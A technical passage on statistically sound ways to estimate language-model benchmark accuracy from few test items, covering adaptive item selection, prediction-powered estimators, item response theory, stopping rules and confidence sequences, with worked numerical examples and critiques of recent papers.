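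Early in a test, the new model's abilities are still uncertain, so FAQ gives extra weight to items whose answers would reveal most about the model's overall accuracy. This extra weight shrinks as results come in. FAQ also chooses the item uniformly at random with a small probability $\tau$, so $q_t(j)$ is never below $\tau/N$. With the usual setting $\tau=0.05$, no result is multiplied by more than 20.

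### How much FAQ saves

Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on two suites of questions, using stored results of about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. One suite was MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other combined five benchmarks of reasoning, science, mathematics and instruction following, with 9,574 questions. They used the older half of the models as historical data and the newer half as test cases. They evaluated each test model 100 times at each budget, with budgets ranging from 2.5% to 25% of the questions.

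The baselines go through the bank in a fixed order and decide at random whether to run each item. The only historical data they use is each item's average pass rate among older models, which helps predict the result, set the chance of running the item, or both. This follows active inference, a method Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès published in 2024. Wu and colleagues picked the best baseline at each budget after seeing the test results, which favours the baselines.

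A method's effective sample size is the number of equal-chance runs that would give the same variance. With complete history, FAQ reached 4 to 5 times the effective sample size of equal-chance sampling and 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best baseline. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 draws gave the same variance as 7,515 equal-chance runs.

The smaller multiple better shows what the method adds, because the larger one compares it with equal-chance sampling, which doesn't use history. The larger multiple also overstates the gain because it ignores the finite-bank correction. With that correction, about 5,000 equal-chance runs without repeats would match FAQ's 1,500 draws. The paper's formula for equal-chance sampling also divides the passes by the *expected* number of runs. This estimate has a higher variance than the plain pass rate, twice as high for a model that passes half the bank. If the reported multiples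 use that variance, the gain over a plain pass rate is even smaller.

The savings shrink when fewer earlier results are available. With 12% to 42% of the older models' results, FAQ still clearly beat the best baseline. With only 0.1%, its lead was small, and it disappeared at the two largest budgets. Wu and colleagues also tried FAQ on GPQA without any earlier GPQA results. They used similar MMLU-Pro questions to estimate what each GPQA question requires, and the gain over choosing questions with equal chances was at most 1.32 times. An organization that tests hundreds of versions of a model on the same bank has the earlier results that FAQ needs. For a new agent benchmark with ten earlier results, the savings would probably be much smaller. Tuning FAQ also takes extra runs on held-out models, which the reported budgets do not include.

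The proof of unbiasedness holds for any number of draws, but the confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation, so Wu and colleagues checked their coverage directly. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true bank accuracy close to 95% of the time, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. At a budget of 7.5%, coverage showed no trend with the model's release date or accuracy. Even the smallest budgets were hundreds of draws, so the results are weak evidence about coverage in a test with 30. An interval with strictly guaranteed coverage is possible, but the simplest one would extend 157 percentage points either side of the estimate after 1,200 draws.

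### Drawing without repeats

FAQ draws with replacement, so it wastes some draws on repeats. If every item were equally likely to be drawn, 3,008 draws from MMLU-Pro would include only about 2,660 different items, and a rule that favors some items repeats them more often. This may partly explain why an active-inference method that uses the same factor model but never runs an item twice overtook FAQ at larger budgets. FAQ gave narrower intervals when the budget was below about 10% of the bank.

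One way to avoid repeats is to set the probability of used items to zero and rescale the rest. Wu and colleagues tried this but left $q_t$ in the formula unchanged, so the recorded probabilities no longer matched the actual ones. The proof of unbiasedness then failed, and coverage fell well below 95% at medium and large budgets, while the error of the estimate hardly improved. Sampling without replacement can still give an unbiased estimate if the draws are given the active-testing weights. The reason to allow repeats is that they make the confidence interval easier to justify. Its normal approximation requires that the variance of the draws stabilize and that no single draw dominate, and both conditions are easier to ensure when every item in the bank can always be drawn.

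Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, combine a similar factor model with draws that never repeat. Their method, PULSE, looks for the best of many models on a fixed bank. It chooses *models* adaptively, testing whichever has the highest plausible accuracy, but picks items for that model with equal chances from the set $U_t$ of items it has not yet run. Each step then gives the estimate

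$$\hat\theta_t=\frac1N\left[\sum_{j\notin U_t}z_j+\lambda\sum_{j\in U_t}\hat p_j+|U_t|\,\big(z_{I_t}-\lambda\hat p_{I_t}\big)\right].$$

The estimate uses the known results directly, fills in the rest with predictions, and corrects those predictions with the last term. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. PULSE chooses $\lambda$ from past results, so the estimate from each step remains unbiased.

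In tests on the same leaderboard data as FAQ, with 500 repetitions, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls to identify the best model 95% of the time than UCB-E, a standard search method that uses only observed results. A version that treated the predictions as real results, without the correction, did worst on both suites and at every budget. Uncorrected predictions can therefore give worse results than using no predictions.

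PULSE's final score for a model can be biased even though the estimate from each step is unbiased. The score is the average of the step estimates, and the number of steps averaged depends on the results. As in the two-run arithmetic example, a model with an unlucky start may get no further tests. The guarantee of finding the best model allows for this by adding up the chances of error over every possible number of tests. An evaluator who wants an unbiased score for the winner should not take it from the search.

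### Averaging over the order of an adaptive draw

The active-testing estimate depends on the order in which the items came up. Rao-Blackwellisation can remove that noise, as Murthy's estimator does for a fixed rule. The probability of an order is the product of the selection probabilities along the way:

$$P(i_1,\dots,i_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}q_t(i_t\mid\text{earlier items and their results}).$$

For a fixed number of draws, the probability of each order depends only on the adaptive rule and the results in the sample, all of which the evaluator knows. The set of items with their results is therefore still sufficient, and averaging over all orders remains valid if each order is weighted in proportion to its probability under the rule.

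In a small example, a bank has two arithmetic items and two coding items. The script picks the first item uniformly at random. After a pass, it picks the other item on the same topic with probability 0.6 and each of the remaining two with probability 0.2. After a fail, those probabilities change to 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. The sample contains an arithmetic item that the model passed and a coding item that it failed.

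| Order | Probability | Active-testing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, then coding | $0.25\times0.2=0.05$ | 0.500 |
| Coding, then arithmetic | $0.25\times0.4=0.10$ | 0.417 |

The weighted average is $(0.05\times0.500+0.10\times0.417)/0.15=0.444$. Treating both orders as equally likely would give 0.458 and bring back some bias.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of items. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders, and for each of them the evaluator has to work out what the rule would have done at every step. If the rule depends only on the results so far and not on their order, she can work through the 1,024 subsets of the sample instead. This shortcut doesn't work for FAQ, because it updates its estimates of the model's abilities by an approximation that gives slightly different values for different orders.

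Averaging over a few hundred orders drawn at random with the correct probabilities takes less computation. This is also unbiased, but it removes only part of the noise, and drawing orders with the correct probabilities can be difficult. For most evaluations, the computation would be better used to improve the predictions.

### Cheap predictions without adaptive choice

An evaluator can use predictions and still pick her items with equal chances. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023 on which Tolochinsky and colleagues build. With a prediction $a_j$ for every item and a random sample $s$ of $n$ real results, a general form is

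$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j+\frac1n\sum_{i\in s}(z_i-\lambda a_i).$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives $\hat\theta_a$, and $\lambda=0$ gives the plain pass rate. The best $\lambda$ is the covariance of $z$ and $a$ divided by the variance of $a$. With this value, the estimate's variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the plain pass rate, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and results. In the earlier example with 100 items from a bank of 1,000, the best $\lambda$ lowers the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.8 for guesses that are right 90% of the time. For guesses made by coin toss, the best $\lambda$ is zero. Estimating $\lambda$ from the same results introduces a small bias, which the evaluator can avoid by setting $\lambda$ from earlier data.

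The predictions often come from a language model that acts as judge, with people checking only a sample of its verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, larger reductions occurred only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

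Typical savings can be well below one half. Suppose a judge and a model each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The judge's score records whether their answers agree. Its squared correlation with the true score is 0.26, so using the judge saves 26% of the labels. The limit does not apply directly to FAQ, whose predictions come from other models' results on the same items. But with equal-chance sampling, a fivefold gain would require a squared correlation of 0.8, whatever the source of the predictions.

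Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, look for extra information in the tested model itself. For each problem, other models write two solutions, and the tested model says which it prefers. Let $g_i$ stand for the two solutions and the preference. A function $\tau(x_i,g_i)$ predicts from the problem $x_i$ and this signal whether the model's own answer is right, and $m(x_i)$ is the average of that prediction over fresh signals for the same problem. The one-step estimator, in the compact form of the conference slides by Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, is

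$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[z_i-\tau(x_i,g_i)+m(x_i)\big].$$

For a given problem, $\tau$ averages to $m$ by construction, so the two terms cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased even if $\tau$ predicts badly. This holds only if the evaluator did not fit $\tau$ to the same item and the fresh signals come from the same process. The items must also be independent draws from a population, so the target is generalized accuracy.

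Dong and colleagues tested ten models on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 (30 competition problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics), with Gemini 3 Flash as $\tau$ and two choices of the models that write the solutions. They compared estimates from a subset of each benchmark with accuracy on the full set. On 50 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a plain pass rate of 94.0% and one-step estimates of 88.8% and 90.8%, while its full-set accuracy was 84.8%. In their tables, the one-step estimator was closer to full-set accuracy than the plain pass rate in 53 of 60 comparisons, further away in six and equally close in one. For Qwen3-Next on AIME, the plain pass rate matched the full-set accuracy of 73.3%, but one of the one-step estimates was 78.7%.

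It is hard to see why the method should work this well. The signal reduces the variance only if it carries information about that particular answer beyond what the problem already determines. Dong and colleagues argue that it does, because the same model gives both the answer and the preference. But if these come from separate calls, they are independent once the problem is fixed, even though the same model produces both. The correction would then only add noise, which would not bring the estimate closer in 53 of 60 cases. In their simulation, the answer and the auxiliary solutions share a random component by design. The experiments with real models seem to use separate calls, so their results need another explanation. The tables also include only one subset per benchmark. Until someone repeats the test over many random subsets, prediction-powered estimates from older models' results are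 the safer choice.

### Tiny, wrong and zero probabilities

Every weighted estimate in this section depends on the recorded probabilities. If some are tiny, the estimate is unbiased but usually wrong. Suppose a script picks coding items, which make up half of the two-topic bank, with a total probability of only 1% per draw. Each coding result then has a weight of 50. In 100 draws, there is a 74% chance that the sample has no coding item that the model passed, which puts the estimate at around 45% instead of 60%. Otherwise, each coding pass adds 50 points. Without a coding pass, the standard error that the evaluator calculates is typically about 1.5 points, while the true figure is 27. A floor on the probabilities, such as FAQ's, prevents this.

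Wrongly recorded probabilities bias the estimate, and more draws won't help. If the script picks arithmetic 60% of the time but logs 50%, every result gets a weight of 1 and the estimate averages 66% instead of the true 60%. This can happen when a programmer adds a filter after the line that writes the log, or when someone skips an item that takes too long. Good predictions reduce the bias, because the wrong weights apply only to the prediction errors. With the correct predictions of 90% for arithmetic and 30% for the other topic, the bias disappears. If the prediction for arithmetic is 80% instead, the estimate averages 61%. Estimators with this property are called doubly robust, because either correct probabilities or correct predictions are enough to avoid bias. The evaluator can also check the log by adding up the weights for each topic. Here, arithmetic would have about 60% of the total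 weight but make up only 50% of the bank.

Weighting can't correct for an item that has zero probability of being picked, because that item never contributes a result. If the script never picks coding items, the weighted estimate tends to 45%, as though the model failed them all. With FAQ's formula, the predictions for those items go into the estimate and no results correct them. The original stay-or-switch script has this problem at every draw after the first, because it gives one of the two topics a probability of zero.

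## What is estimated when a fixed rule picks the items?

Weighting can't correct for items with no chance of selection, and in some tests almost every item has no chance. Computerized adaptive testing, a method from educational testing, always gives the test taker the item expected to reveal most about their ability. Given the results so far, that item has a selection probability of 1 and all the others have 0. Instead of weights, the method uses a statistical model to predict the results on the items it leaves out.

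### Item response theory

That statistical model comes from item response theory, which describes each test taker by an ability and each item by a difficulty and a discrimination. In the two-parameter version, a language model with ability $\eta$ passes item $j$ with probability

$$p_j(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\eta-b_j)}} .$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model passes the item half the time. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how steeply the chance of a pass rises around that point. A model whose ability is 2 above the difficulty passes 88% of the time if $a_j=1$ and 98% of the time if $a_j=2$. Evaluators estimate the difficulties and discriminations beforehand from other models' results, a step called calibration, and then hold them fixed.

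An item's information measures how much one result on it narrows down the ability:

$$I_j(\eta)=a_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j).$$

This is the variance of $a_j(z_j-p_j)$, the slope of the log-likelihood in $\eta$. Information adds up over items, and one divided by the total approximates the variance of the ability estimate. For a given discrimination, an item's information is largest when the model has a 50% chance of passing. With $a_j=1$, the information is 0.25 at a 50% chance and 0.09 at a 90% chance. High discrimination can make up for a chance far from 50%, since an item with $a_j=2$ has information 0.36 at a 90% chance.

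An adaptive test starts from a guess at the model's ability, runs the item that is most informative at that ability, updates the guess and repeats. The next item is usually harder after a pass and easier after a fail. The pass rate therefore moves towards 50%, if the item bank has enough items at the model's level.

In a large bank where every item has a discrimination of 1 and the difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3, a model with ability 2 would pass 78% of the items and a model with ability −2 would pass 22%. In an adaptive test, both would pass about half the items they are given, so only the difficulty of those items would distinguish them. When all discriminations are equal, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. Fifteen passes on 30 items therefore give an estimate near 2 if the difficulties are near 2,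 and near −2 if they are near −2.

### From ability back to bank accuracy

To estimate bank accuracy, the evaluator keeps the results she has and fills in the rest with the formula's predictions at the estimated ability $\hat\eta$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{IRT}}=\frac1N\left[\sum_{i\in s}z_i+\sum_{j\notin s}p_j(\hat\eta)\right].$$

For the model with ability 2 and 30 items from the bank above, the approximate standard errors are:

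| Items | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn with equal chances | Plain pass rate | 7.5 points |
| Drawn with equal chances | Converted from ability | 6.3 points |
| Most informative each time | Converted from ability | 4.4 points |

If the formula is right, the adaptive test is as precise as a plain pass rate on nearly three times as many items. But unlike the estimators in the previous section, $\hat\theta_{\text{IRT}}$ has no term that corrects wrong predictions.

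Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) introduced this conversion for language models in *tinyBenchmarks*, using a version of the formula with several abilities. Their test was not adaptive. They grouped items with similar estimated parameters, ran one item from each group and weighted it by the group's size. They used results from 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, calibrating on three quarters of the models and testing on the rest. On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 items gave an average error of about 2 percentage points. For a model that passes 65% of MMLU, the plain pass rate on 100 items drawn with equal chances would have an average error of about 3.8 points. Equal-chance sampling would need about four times as many items to halve that error, so the method offers a real gain, but one much smaller than the 140-fold reduction in items that the paper reports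 against running all of MMLU.

Their final estimate averages the weighted pass rate and $\hat\theta_{\text{IRT}}$, because if the formula behind $\hat\theta_{\text{IRT}}$ is wrong, it causes a bias that does not shrink as the sample grows. If $v$ is the variance of the weighted pass rate and $b$ is the typical bias of $\hat\theta_{\text{IRT}}$, estimated from earlier models, the weighted pass rate gets a weight of $b^2/(v+b^2)$. With a bias of 3 points and a true rate of 78%, this weight would be about a third for 100 items drawn with equal probability and 84% for 1,000.

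### Ignorable selection

It may seem that an ability estimate should account for how the rule chose the items. The likelihood shows why it need not. The probability of the whole record, items and results together, is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} q_t(i_t\mid\text{past})\;p_{i_t}(\eta)^{z_t}\big[1-p_{i_t}(\eta)\big]^{1-z_t},$$

where $i_t$ is the item run at step $t$ and $z_t$ is its result. The selection probabilities $q_t$ depend on earlier items and results but not on $\eta$, so they multiply the likelihood by a constant and do not affect which ability fits best. Under a fixed rule, each of them is simply 1. The likelihood is therefore the same as if the evaluator had chosen these items before the test.

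In 1976, Donald Rubin gave general conditions for when the selection of items can be ignored, treating unobserved results as missing data. Selection is ignorable for likelihood methods if it depends only on what the analyst has recorded. It is not ignorable if, for example, an engineer drops an item because she saw the model fail it in an unrecorded trial run.

An estimate can be biased even when the selection of items is ignorable. Bias is an average over all the results the model might have produced, and different results would have led the rule to pick different items. In the earlier two-run example, the script's choices were ignorable and the arithmetic pass rate was the maximum-likelihood estimate, yet it averaged 85.5% instead of 90%.

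Ability estimates have the same problem in short tests. The estimate is infinite if the model has passed or failed every item (Kim, Ahn and Min, 2025, *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*). Many evaluators avoid this by assuming in advance that abilities follow a normal distribution, which pulls the estimates toward that distribution's mean. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a 30-item adaptive test of the model with ability 2 gives an average estimate of roughly 1.76. Converted to bank accuracy, that is about 75% instead of 78%. A model with ability −2 would get about 25% instead of 22%. Both errors shrink as the test gets longer.

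### When the most informative item is the best choice

Kim and colleagues studied tests that measure one ability, where the formula for the chance of a pass is known and questions are available at any difficulty within a range. They proved that always asking the most informative question is optimal in long tests. After $n$ questions, the chance that the estimate misses the true ability by more than a small margin $\epsilon$ falls roughly as $e^{-nI\epsilon^2/2}$, where $I$ is the largest information any question can have. No method that eventually finds the true ability can make this chance fall faster, apart from terms that are negligible for small $\epsilon$.

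With several abilities, an item can be informative about one and useless for another. Lee and Li (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, analyse a rule that picks the item expected to leave the smallest total variance across the ability estimates, if desired with less weight on abilities of secondary interest. They prove that this rule, combined with maximum likelihood, reaches the lowest mean squared error possible for an unbiased estimator as the test grows. The result requires that:

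- the evaluator knows every item's parameters exactly;
- the bank consists of a limited number of item types, with enough copies of each to fill a whole test;
- the items between them measure every ability;
- one mix of item types is better than all others.

If every item has its own parameters, as in most benchmarks, Lee and Li show only that the estimate converges to the true abilities and becomes normally distributed. Even this result requires the information per item to converge to a nonzero limit at every ability. Whether the rule is still optimal remains open, as does the effect of calibration errors or a wrong formula.

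The rule greatly reduced error in their simulations. With two abilities, 30-item tests and a pool of 200 different items, the mean squared error for the main ability averaged 0.15 when the rule put a tenth of the weight on the second ability, compared with 0.62 under random selection. In one run with 30 item types and equal weight on both abilities, the rule picked only five of the types. That is efficient if the formula holds for all 30, but no one could detect a problem with the other 25 from the results.

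### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the fixed rule to language models. They fitted the two-parameter formula to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 checkpoints saved during training. They reported the ability as the score and did not convert it to a pass rate.

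They reported three measures of quality for different numbers of items. Rank distance compares a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark with its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same skill. Step-to-step variation is the total up-and-down movement of the score during training, divided by its net change, so a steady rise scores about 1. Lower is better for both. The third measure is the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints in training and their scores, which is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint. The first two came out as follows:

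| Items and score | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 100 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

Scoring by ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance. At 100 items, adaptive selection accounts for most of the improvement in variation. At 500 items, the rank distances are nearly equal, at 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3. The rank correlation at 100 items is 0.64 for accuracy on random items, 0.71 for ability on random items and 0.85 for the adaptive test.

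These are good reasons to use the method for tracking a training run, but none of the three measures compares the result with bank accuracy. The method is also designed to avoid items with low discrimination, and items with wrong answer keys tend to have low discrimination. A 100-item adaptive test on MMLU contained an average of 0.01 mislabeled items, compared with 0.75 in a random sample. Excluding mislabeled items gives a better measure of skill, but they still count towards bank accuracy.

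The calibration also limits which models the test can measure. If none of the 102 models solved certain items, the formula gives all those items the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches them, and their equal ratings don't show which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly refitting the difficulty estimates with newer models.

### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

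*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) deals with this limit by generating new items. Its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, covers refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, instruction following and resistance to sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). The method uses the one-parameter formula, in which every item's discrimination is 1.

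Wang and colleagues set the scale by having nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters attempt each item 40 times. They kept the items that at least one of these models passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 "anchor" items per category. A new model first takes an adaptive test on the anchors. If its ability lies outside the range of the nine, a search program adds complications, such as a role-play frame or a length limit, to simple requests until the new model passes about half the time. The nine models then attempt these new items to establish the items' difficulty.

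Wang and colleagues tested this on five models from other families, which gave 20 combinations of model and category. They compared each adaptive estimate with the estimate from all the anchors. For models within the range of the nine, the average gap was 0.13 to 0.24, depending on the category. In the seven combinations outside it, the gaps were mostly larger. Two of them show how much the estimates depended on the items:

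| Model and category | Adaptive anchors | All anchors | Adaptive anchors and new items | All anchors and new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

If the best of the nine models handles a harmful request safely half the time, the formula applied to the first row gives Falcon a failure rate on that request of 2% with the adaptive estimate, 7% with all the anchors and 10% with the new items included. A safety evaluator who used only the short adaptive test would have estimated the failure rate at about a fifth of the final figure.

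In the second row, the two estimates that include the new items differ by 0.61, although their reported standard errors are only 0.04 and 0.02. Those standard errors assume that the formula and the item difficulties are exactly right. If they were, the choice of items could not change the estimate this much, so a single ability probably does not describe this model's resistance to sycophancy well.

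### Models with unusual strengths

An adaptive test can badly misestimate the accuracy of a model that is strong where the calibration models were weak. Suppose half the items in a large bank are arithmetic, with a discrimination of 2, and half are coding, with a discrimination of 1. Difficulties in each half are spread evenly from −3 to 3. The calibration models were about equally good at both topics, so a single ability described them well. A new model has an ability of 1 in arithmetic and −1 in coding, and its true accuracy on the bank is 51%.

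The best arithmetic items carry four times as much information as the best coding items, so the rule picks only arithmetic items. The ability estimate settles near 1. The formula predicts the same ability in coding, and the ability estimate converts to 66% accuracy on the whole bank. A longer test reduces the standard error, but the accuracy estimate stays 15 points too high until the useful arithmetic items run out.

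Maia Polo and colleagues tested 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology and finance, and found that estimates of these models' performance on MMLU were only slightly worse than those for ordinary models. But the items they used covered the whole benchmark, and their formula allowed for several abilities. They still expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly.

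*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) compares formulas with one ability and with several, using a dataset of 65 models and 163 tasks. The main formula has a general ability that affects every item and three more specific ones. The rule picks the items that most reduce the uncertainty of the predicted results on the target tasks, so it favors items that give information about the abilities those tasks need. After 16 items, the predicted pass rates on 112 tasks that the new model had not attempted were off by less than 7 points on average, and the one-ability version did worse. After 128 items, the average error was still between 5 and 6 points. Some of this is noise in the pass rates used for comparison, but the slow improvement suggests that much of the error comes from the formula.

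An evaluator can check for such errors by also running some items drawn uniformly at random. In the arithmetic and coding example, 100 such items would give an estimate with a standard error of 5 points, small enough to detect a 15-point error. She can also remove the bias by using the predictions from the adaptive test as the guesses in $\hat\theta_a$.

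## What if testing stops because of the results so far?

The calculations above mostly assumed that the number of runs was fixed in advance, but evaluators often have reasons to stop sooner. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks costs hundreds of US dollars in tokens. The model may also pass so many early items that the rest seem unnecessary, or a safety team may end a test at the first serious failure. A rule for ending testing based on the results so far is called a stopping rule. It can bias the pass rate even if the evaluator draws every item at random.

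### A plan that can stop after two items

Suppose an evaluator runs two items and stops if the model passes both. Otherwise, she runs two more. If the model passes each item independently with probability $p$, the plain pass rate averages

$$p^2+\tfrac14\cdot4p(1-p)^3+\tfrac12\cdot5p^2(1-p)^2+\tfrac34\cdot2p^3(1-p)=p+\tfrac12p^2(1-p).$$

The first term covers the early stop, and the others cover one, two and three passes in four items. At $p=0.7$, the observed pass rate averages 77%, about 7 points above the true rate. The average is too high because a lucky start ends the test, while an unlucky start is averaged with two more items.

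Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for this bias. Each run adds $p$ passes on average whatever came before, so the number of passes averages $p\,E[n]$, where $n$ is now random. The number of passes is also $\hat\theta n$, where $\hat\theta$ is the plain pass rate. It follows that

$$E[\hat\theta]-p=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta,n)}{E[n]} .$$

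The pass rate is too high if good results tend to shorten the test and too low if they tend to lengthen it. Even stopping when the money runs out can bias the pass rate. Suppose a pass costs \$10 and a failure costs \$30, because a failing agent keeps trying until it reaches a time limit. With $p=0.7$ and a budget for about 20 runs, the pass rate averages about 1 percentage point too low.

### Counting the orders that the plan allows

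M. A. Girshick, Frederick Mosteller and L. J. Savage showed in 1946 how to remove the bias. Their method starts with a crude estimate, which is 1 if the first item passes and 0 if it fails. This estimate is unbiased because the evaluator always runs the first item. Rao-Blackwellisation then replaces it with its average given the final numbers of passes and fails. All orders of results that the plan allows and that give those numbers are equally likely, so the average is the share of these orders that start with a pass.

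| Result | Allowed orders | Starting with a pass | Plain pass rate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass, stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 passes in 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 pass in 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 passes in 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 passes in 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Multiplying each estimate by its probability confirms that it averages to $p$:

$$p^2+p(1-p)^3+2p^2(1-p)^2+p^3(1-p)=p^2+p(1-p)\big[(1-p)+p\big]^2=p .$$

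The counts are also complete for this plan, so this is the minimum-variance unbiased estimator.

The plain pass rate is the same kind of average, but calculated as if the evaluator had fixed the number of items in advance. With four items, two passes could then come in six orders, three of which start with a pass, which gives 50%. Under the actual plan, two passes followed by two fails can't occur, because the test would have ended after the second item. That leaves five orders, two of which start with a pass, which gives 40%. The same calculation works for items drawn without replacement from a finite bank, since every possible order with the same number of passes and fails is still equally likely.

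Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha (2020), in *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation*, review this method for any plan that is certain to stop eventually. The method always gives an unbiased estimate, but sometimes no unbiased estimator has the smallest variance for every $p$. Suppose the evaluator stops after two items if the results differ and runs a third if they agree. She could add any constant $t$ to the estimates for one and for two passes in three items, and subtract $t/2$ from the estimate for stopping after two. The average estimate would not change, but the $t$ that gives the smallest variance depends on $p$.

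Removing the bias does not always bring the estimate closer to the truth. In the four-item plan, the root mean squared error at $p=0.7$ is 30 points for the unbiased estimate and 27 for the plain pass rate. At $p=0.3$, it is 27 points for the unbiased estimate and 29 for the plain pass rate. The unbiased estimate is still 100% when the test stops after two passes. It averages to $p$ only because the estimates after longer tests are lower, so the correction does not help a reader who sees only the reports of tests that stopped early.

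The bias is smaller in larger tests. Suppose the evaluator runs 50 items, stops if the model passes at least 35, and otherwise runs 50 more. At $p=0.7$, the plain pass rate averages about 1.3 points too high. If the test runs all 100 items and the model passes 65, the unbiased estimate is 63.3%.

### Testing until a set number of failures

A safety evaluator might instead run items until the model has failed $r$ times. The last result is then always a failure, and the other $r-1$ failures can fall anywhere among the first $n-1$ items. The share of orders that start with a failure, and so the unbiased estimate of the failure rate $q$, is

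$$\hat q=\frac{r-1}{n-1}.$$

If testing stops at the $r$-th failure, on item $n$, the plain failure rate $r/n$ is too high on average because the test always ends on a failure. When the true failure rate is 10% and $r=5$, it averages 12.1%. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that $(r-1)/(n-1)$ is unbiased. If the fifth failure comes at item 50, this estimate is $4/49$, or 8.2%, instead of the plain 10%. Haldane's approximate variance, $r(n-r)/[n^2(n-1)]$, gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points.

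*Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945), a note in *Nature*, describes Haldane's use of the method with a haemacytometer, an instrument for counting blood cells. The observer stops after recording a fixed number of cells. The method suits rare events because the relative error hardly depends on how rare they are. When failures are rare and testing stops at the $r$th failure, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{r-2}$ times the failure rate, so 27 failures give a relative error of about 20%. Reaching 27 failures takes about 270 items on average at a failure rate of 10% and about 2,700 at 1%.

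Stopping at the first failure is the extreme case. The probability that it comes at item $n$ is $q(1-q)^{n-1}$, so an unbiased estimate $h(n)$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}h(n)\,q(1-q)^{n-1}=q,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}h(n)(1-q)^{n-1}=1,$$

for every $q$. A power series that equals 1 everywhere has a constant term of 1 and no other terms. The only unbiased estimate is therefore 100% if the first item fails and 0% otherwise. A model that first fails at item 1,000 gets the same estimate as one that first fails at item 2.

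The obvious alternative, $1/n$, is badly biased. By Shin and colleagues' formula for this case, its average is $q\ln(1/q)/(1-q)$, which is 0.256 when the true failure rate $q$ is 0.1. Its root mean squared error there is 32 points, slightly worse than the absurd unbiased estimate's 30. An interval is more useful than either estimate. If the first failure comes at item 50, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.05% to 7.3%.

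This plan does suit estimating $1/q$, the average number of tasks up to and including the first failure, which has no unbiased estimator when $n$ is fixed. Tarafdar and colleagues show that testing until a set number of events gives an unbiased estimate of it, which here is $n/r$. If the fifth failure comes at item 50, the estimate is one failure every 10 tasks.

### Intervals that remain valid whenever testing stops

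The evaluator needs a definite stopping rule to count the allowed orders. If she looks at the results every day and stops when they seem clear enough, she can't say which orders would have made her stop earlier. Ordinary confidence intervals don't help, because their guarantee assumes a fixed $n$. If she calculates a 95% interval at five evenly spaced points in a long test, the chance that at least one of them misses the true value is about 14%. If she could keep testing and recalculating forever, an interval would eventually miss it.

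A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain the true value with a probability of at least 95%. The interval at the moment of stopping is then valid whatever the reason for stopping. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, trace the idea to Herbert Robbins and others and construct such a sequence for a finite collection. Applied to a bank of $N$ items whose results don't vary, the method works as follows:

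1. Before testing, give every possible number of passing items $M$, from 0 to $N$, a starting probability. These can all be equal.
2. After each result, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. Keep every $M$ whose starting probability is less than 20 times its current probability.

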